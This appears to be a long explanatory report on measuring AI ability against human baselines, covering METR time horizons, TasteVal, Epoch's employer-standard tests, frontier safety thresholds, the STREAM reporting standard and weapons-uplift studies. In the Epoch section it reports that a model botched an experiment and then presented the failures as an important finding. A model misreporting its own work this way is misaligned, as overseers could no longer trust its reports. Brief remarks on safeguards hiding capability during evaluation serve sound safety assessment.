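The critics' other main objection is to the tasks. According to Witkin, about a third of the wider collection from which METR took most of its tasks had public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored them for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or mistakes that can't be undone. The average was 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points.

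Witkin points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline finding. But those models are now old, and success rates had been rising about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

The type of work matters even more. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. A horizon for "AI" therefore means little unless the report also names the field.

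Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, he finds that horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated the METR horizons by converting scores on a general index of AI ability. If the two companies judged task length by how long their own staff take, and those staff know the code well, the difference between maintainers and contractors could also account for a factor of 5 to 18 of the gap. The remaining gap would still suggest that messy work inside a company is considerably harder for AI than METR's tasks.

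### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

To measure a model's time horizon accurately, METR needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and it has been running out of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original graph took people eight hours or less. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models progressed during 2025.

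In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this helped only briefly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which appeared the next month, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

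Human baselines become more expensive as tasks get longer. Having two people try each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. At the old hourly rates, this would cost $160,000 to $320,000 before bonuses, and about twice as much if half the attempts failed, as before.

METR's November 2026 update uses new, harder tasks, and the best public models reach about 27 hours on the ones with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

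The update also includes tasks that can't be graded automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are informative, but they depend on human judgement in a way the original graph didn't, so the choice of graders now matters as well as the choice of testers.

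People who work without AI are also becoming harder to find. In METR's recent study of AI's effect on software development speed, some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to help with them. METR concluded that the real speed-up was probably larger than its raw data showed. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is no longer very informative.

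### TasteVal and the best of several experts

Researchers can also give people and models the same amount of some other resource and compare how far each gets. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this with the computing power used in AI experiments. It measures how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, which the paper calls experimental research taste.

TasteVal has eight open-ended problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. The person or model being tested decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code without being told whether its instructions come from a human. This removes the advantage of being a fast programmer. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

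The human baseline is unusually strong. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and assigned at least two to each problem. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. Models were compared with the best expert attempt at each problem, but their own results were averaged over six attempts, so only the humans benefited from choosing the best attempt.

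The main result is a ratio of computing time. If the experts need 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as an expert. Claude Fable 5.1 had a ratio of about 1.7 on seven of the problems, but its interval included 1, so it may not have been better than the experts.

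The ratio can exaggerate small differences. The side with the lower final score counts as having used its full 40 hours, even if it stopped improving long before. Suppose two attempts reach the same score after 20 hours and then stall. Whichever one then gains a tiny amount at the end counts as twice as efficient as the other.

This may help explain why two measures of progress in the same study differ so much. The models' computing ratio has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, while their final score relative to the experts' has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The first figure is useful for estimating how far a fixed supply of computing power will go, and the second for judging how much better the results are.

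The interval around the 2.3 reflects variation between problems and between the models' attempts, but not the chance that other experts would have done better or worse. The experts also couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now do. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that the best model chooses experiments more efficiently than strong, unaided experts on problems with quick feedback. It doesn't test whether an expert using the same model would do better than the model alone.

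### Matching experts' preferences

TASTE, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests judgement before any experiment is run. Models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and their choices are scored against those of experts. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

The model scored 40 points below a perfect 100%, but its score looks better next to the human figure, because people who know the field also disagree about which project is better. Guessing would score 50%, so the model covered about 37% of the distance from guessing to human performance. This estimate is uncertain because, with only 92 pairs, the 95% interval for the model's score runs from about 50% to 69%.

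Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE compares models with experts' preferences rather than with research results. TasteVal avoids this problem because its scores come from experimental results, but it can't test the choice of research problem.

OpenAI's GDPval compares a model's finished work with a professional's work on the same task. This pairing keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from skewing the comparison. But a model's win rate, like a simple error count, doesn't show how much harm its worst failures could do.

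In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They prefer fields where the most capable models are likely to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their choice makes sense for tracking the frontier, but comparing AI with workers in general requires GDPval's broader selection.

### An employer's standard

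Employers usually judge work by whether it is good enough to use, not whether it beats someone else's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) applies this standard to AI attempts at Epoch AI's regular work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Graders used the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI.

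In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

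In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models the following month and found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's general index of AI ability. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. As with METR's software repairs, the result depends on whether the models are compared with an insider or an outsider.

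A model can easily average 82% without producing any acceptable work. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and some matter more than others, but a model can still improve for a long time before it finishes anything an employer would accept unchanged. After that, a little more progress could quickly let it take over many tasks.

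Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the models look somewhat worse. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing the tasks that models can do, AI will always look as though it can't yet do the job.

The employee standard is also an expectation, not a measured human baseline, and employees' first drafts often need revision too. Blind grading of those drafts alongside the models' work would show how far the models are behind employees.

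## Human baselines in safety frameworks and model reports

AI that met Epoch's employee standard would be useful to Epoch, but developers of frontier models treat similar abilities as a possible danger. AI that can do AI research could speed up the development of more powerful AI, and AI that can teach laboratory skills could help someone make a weapon. Developers' safety frameworks describe such dangers and set capability thresholds, the points at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

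### Thresholds that describe people

Many thresholds define a dangerous ability by comparing it with what people can do. These examples come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April:

| Developer | Danger | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree |
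| Anthropic | New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Help "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google | Automated AI research | "Fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" at roughly comparable cost |

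The two thresholds for AI research are similar, but a model could reach one without reaching the other. A model that could replace all of a company's researchers at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's definition but probably not Google's.

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to rate models as High or Critical in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Testing for this hardly needs a human baseline, because evaluators can check whether the attacks work. The framework may change soon, since Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

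Anthropic used to have a lower threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level work. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company rewrote its policy, and the current version has only the threshold for the entire staff. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because one company can't keep the overall risk low if its competitors don't take similar precautions, though it could look as if the company changed the thresholds because models were approaching them. Anthropic also says that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

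The new threshold is harder to test with a human baseline. A company could pay 20 junior researchers to do the same tasks as a model, but it can't give its whole staff a test that represents everything they do in a year.

Anthropic therefore also treats a doubling of the rate of AI progress as a sign of the danger, if automation could plausibly explain it. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as would take two without significant help from AI. If more computing power and better algorithms ordinarily make training nine times as effective each year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Nobody can now observe how fast progress would be without such help, and estimates will become less reliable as the last years without it recede into the past.

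### Ruling a danger out or in

To connect a test with a threshold, evaluators need to decide what a score would mean. A "rule-out" score is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a "rule-in" score is strong evidence that it has one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a multiple-choice test about solving laboratory problems, on which people with an undergraduate science degree average 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert advice on laboratory work, because the test is much easier than the work. But a higher score is only weak evidence that it can.

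The asymmetry arises because the test is easy. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability has a 5% chance of scoring below 60%, while a model without it has a 70% chance. If an evaluator starts out thinking the two are equally likely, a low score reduces the probability of danger from 50% to about 7%. A high score raises it only to 76%, so about a quarter of the models that fail this safety test by scoring high would not have the dangerous ability.

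Easy tests worked well while models were weak. Once models pass them, evaluators need harder, more realistic tests, which cost more and are more difficult to interpret. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company now puts less emphasis on rule-out and rule-in thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This shift may be unavoidable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

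A company may be unable to rule out an ability without having shown that its model has it. Based on test results and expert assessments, OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in its Astra model. In September 2026, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. If a company waits to confirm a dangerous ability before adding safeguards, people may already be using a dangerous model.

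### When a strong baseline is convenient

In a claim about a product, a developer benefits from weak human competitors. In a danger test, strong ones make its model look safer. Suppose a model scores 65% on a biology test:

| Human group | Human score | As a product claim | As a safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science graduates | 50% | Better than graduates | More capable than a novice |
| Biologists with one hour and no reference works | 60% | Better than experts | Expert level not ruled out |
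| The same biologists with a day, reference works and bonuses | 70% | Not yet as good as experts | Below expert level |

The last two rows describe the same people, so a developer could cite the 60% in its advertising and the 70% in its safety report without fabricating either figure.

McCaslin and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which a human group tested under poor conditions can score too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. Developers' incentives can also be mixed, because even in a report about risk, a developer may want customers and investors to know that its model rivals expert biologists.

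The comparison group should depend on the threat. If the worry is that a novice could do something only trained biologists can do now, both groups are relevant, because testing novices shows how much help they need and testing biologists shows how much the model might provide. If the worry is that a well-funded team could do without a world-leading specialist, ordinary biologists are too weak a comparison. In another invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts average 62% on a test, but the microbiologists among them average 71.2% on questions in their main field. A model scoring 65% would be above the average expert but below the specialists it might replace.

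Developers also have less incentive to look for the settings that give the best score when they test a model for danger than when they advertise it, because a poor set-up can make the model seem harmless. Safeguards can have the same effect. If the model refuses to answer dangerous questions, the test measures its refusals, and a user who gets past them may find the model much more capable than its score suggests. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to state which safeguards were active and what the evaluators did to draw out the model's full ability. They also suggest reporting the model's maximum score as well as its average, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

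### What STREAM requires

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers question-and-answer tests and other benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, and has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Main subject |
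|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What danger the test is about and what scores would mean |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The questions, the answer key and the graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | How evaluators drew out the model's abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or the reason for leaving them out |
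| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion and what would have changed it |

A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because each test has either human or automatic graders, and either has a human baseline or doesn't. At most 23 criteria apply to a test with a human baseline and one type of grader.

Three criteria apply when there is a human baseline. First, the report must give the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, it must also describe how evaluators recruited them. Calling participants "experts" isn't enough, since the word could mean a doctoral student or someone with 20 years' experience in a different branch of biology. The report should also disclose any likely bias in the sample, such as recruiting everyone from one research group.

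Second, the report must give the human scores. Full credit requires a measure of uncertainty and an explanation of why the evaluators chose a particular summary statistic, such as an average. The report must also disclose important differences between the human test and the AI test. For example, the people may have answered only questions in their own field, or only a random selection of the questions.

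Third, the report must state how much time people had and what resources they could use, such as the internet or specialist software. For full credit, it must also say how evaluators motivated them and how long they typically spent on a question. McCaslin and colleagues advise giving people enough time, suitable tools and strong incentives, and cite the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, among their sources.

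All this information has to be in the model report itself, even if another organization tested the people and published the details elsewhere. That seems reasonable, because otherwise a reader would have to search a dozen papers to find out what "expert level" means in one report.

The other two criteria apply when there is no human baseline. The report must explain why, which could be that testing people would be too expensive, illegal or unsafe, or that it would be pointless because earlier models already scored far above experts. The report must also offer another way to interpret the score. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts to agree on what scores would be worrying or, for a model that isn't among the most capable, comparing its score with that of a model that is.

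#### The missing audit of the human side

None of the 28 criteria requires evaluators to audit the human answers, though some would help prevent mistakes. A report must describe how the answer key was made. When people grade the answers, it must also say how much the graders agreed and whether they knew who wrote each answer. But McCaslin and colleagues deliberately judge only the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a report can get full credit for stating that nobody checked the answer key.

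In a dangerous-capability evaluation, overlooking experts' mistakes can hide a risk. Suppose experts score 66% and a model scores 63%, and the developer reports that the model is below expert level. If graders had given the experts five percentage points for wrong answers but graded the model's answers accurately, the experts' true score would be 61%, and the model would be ahead. Evaluators could guard against this by regrading a random sample of expert and model answers without knowing which are which. This would add little to the cost because the human groups are usually small.

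RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) has a wider scope than STREAM. It covers both benchmarks and experiments on people who use AI, from the design of a test to its documentation. It is intended partly for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk and face specific evaluation requirements under the EU AI Act. McCaslin and colleagues mention that RAND's checklist includes comparison scores and registering the analysis plan in advance. They also describe tests for dangerous abilities as a key part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

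### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and no report met the other seven. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete description of what results would have overturned the conclusion.

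Results for individual tests were lower than the 16 suggests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The companies could therefore have improved their reports a good deal just by copying each other's practices. For example, on a virology test that all three used, only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals, but it was also the only one without human scores.

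Reed and colleagues looked up the human scores missing from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model scored higher than experts on three of the six tests and could plausibly have equalled them on the other three. Google's report showed that the model was better than earlier Gemini models, but not that it was already around expert level on these tests.

However, this comparison has the kind of flaw that developers should disclose under STREAM. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct option in each question, while Gemini had to choose only one. In the easier format, o3 scored 59%. It scored 44% when SecureBio, which designed the test, later used the harder format, though the question sets also differed slightly. Part of any lead Gemini had over the virologists therefore probably came from the easier format.

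The easier format also obscured progress between models. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 model both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology. On the harder version, o1 scored 35%, nine points below o3. This is a serious fault in a safety report, because a test that no longer registers improvement can't show that a model is approaching a threshold.

Two of the three researchers independently assessed most of the tests, then all three discussed their differences and asked the companies for objections. For Gemini, only one researcher made the first assessment. All three had helped write STREAM, so they could be expected to find its criteria useful. They think model reports have generally become more detailed over time, and the results from spring 2025 may not apply to the same companies now.

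### New models compared with old ones

Some 2026 reports make each test's purpose clearer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections for the tests used to assess High and Critical biological abilities, and lists "additional informational assessments" under their own heading. This lets readers tell which results the safety rating depends on, which is part of what STREAM requires.

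OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and chemistry, Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The same model's work never met Epoch's standard for an employee. The two results are compatible because a model can greatly speed up research even if people have to correct everything it produces.

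SecureBio tested the same model before its release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct leap. The testers had access to a version without biological safeguards, so refusals didn't hide its abilities. They found that an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused a type of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release, although OpenAI had received preliminary findings two weeks earlier.

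Anthropic also compares new models with earlier ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 bases its overall conclusion about dangerous abilities on the finding that the model doesn't exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 isn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release.

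This shortcut is sensible because if a stronger model is already available with adequate safeguards, a weaker one with the same safeguards should add little risk. But any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect when evaluators keep comparing models with each other. If each of ten new models scores three points higher than the one before, no single release looks like a large gain, but the tenth scores 30 points higher than the model that preceded them all. Anthropic's comparisons are less exposed to this than comparisons with the previous model would be, because the shortcut doesn't apply to a model that surpasses the most capable one.

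A human baseline can prevent ratcheting because it stays roughly fixed, but it becomes less useful once models score far above it. If experts score 40% on a test and two successive models score 75% and 85%, the human score doesn't help evaluators decide whether the extra ten points are dangerous. They then need either a harder test or a direct measurement of what people can do with the model's help.

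### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign people to do the task with or without the system, usually allowing both groups to use the internet. The group without AI is the baseline.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support, and because different fields use it for different questions. In AI safety research, it usually refers to added ability that could create or increase a risk. In research on human performance, it can mean any measurable gain from AI, so the Kenyan trial of AI Consult would also count as an uplift study.

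*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of biological, chemical and related dangers, including these:

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team study, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | At most a mild benefit, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant difference |
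| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people in a laboratory | No evidence of a benefit |
| Computer-based study, 2026 | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

The null results are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. If the laboratory study split its eight participants evenly and scored each as a success or a failure, the result could have been statistically significant only if everyone in one group succeeded and everyone in the other failed. Small studies are the most likely to find no significant difference, which is the reassuring result in a danger test. A developer should instead have to show that the confidence interval excludes a worrying increase.

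The 4.16 ratio also needs careful interpretation, because it depends heavily on how well the group without AI does. If AI raises accuracy from 5% to 20%, the ratio is 4 and the gain is 15 percentage points. If it raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, the ratio is only 2, but the gain is 40 points. A control group that tried less hard or lacked ordinary reference works would make the ratio larger and the AI system look more dangerous.

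*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), a larger trial in a real laboratory, tested 153 novices and found that AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. If the researchers divided the novices evenly and about half of each group succeeded, the margin of error around the difference would be about 16 percentage points, compared with about 50 for a trial of 15 teams. A trial of 153 people can therefore rule out a very large effect, such as the 30-point increase that McCaslin and colleagues use in one of their invented thresholds, but could miss a gain of ten points.

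The computer-based study got a very different result with models from around the same time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Perhaps the models helped novices answer questions much more than they helped them do the practical work, since a novice with the right instructions can still contaminate a sample or misjudge whether it is healthy. The tasks and participants also differed, so the two studies can't show how much of the gap comes from practical skill. Both studies tested models that are now well behind the frontier, so neither shows that current models are safe.

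#### What "without AI" means

Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for its threshold on replacing scarce specialists. A third baseline is whatever is already publicly available, which Google also considers when deciding whether releasing a model would add much risk.

The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Suppose 2% of novices could complete some dangerous task without generative AI, 4% with the best models of 2023, 7% with today's public models and 8% with a new model. The new model then adds six percentage points compared with no generative AI, four compared with the 2023 models and one compared with today's public models. The last figure is the most relevant to whether releasing the new model would make the world more dangerous. But a government that wants to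 know how much protection it needs should use the first, because it faces the total risk from all models.

Researchers may also find it hard to keep the control group free of AI, because people who search the internet may read AI-written summaries without meaning to. If the summaries improve the control group's work, the new model will appear to add less, and therefore look safer. Researchers can block the summaries if they want to measure the effect of AI as a whole. To measure what a new model adds to the tools people already have, they can leave the summaries in and record how often people see them.
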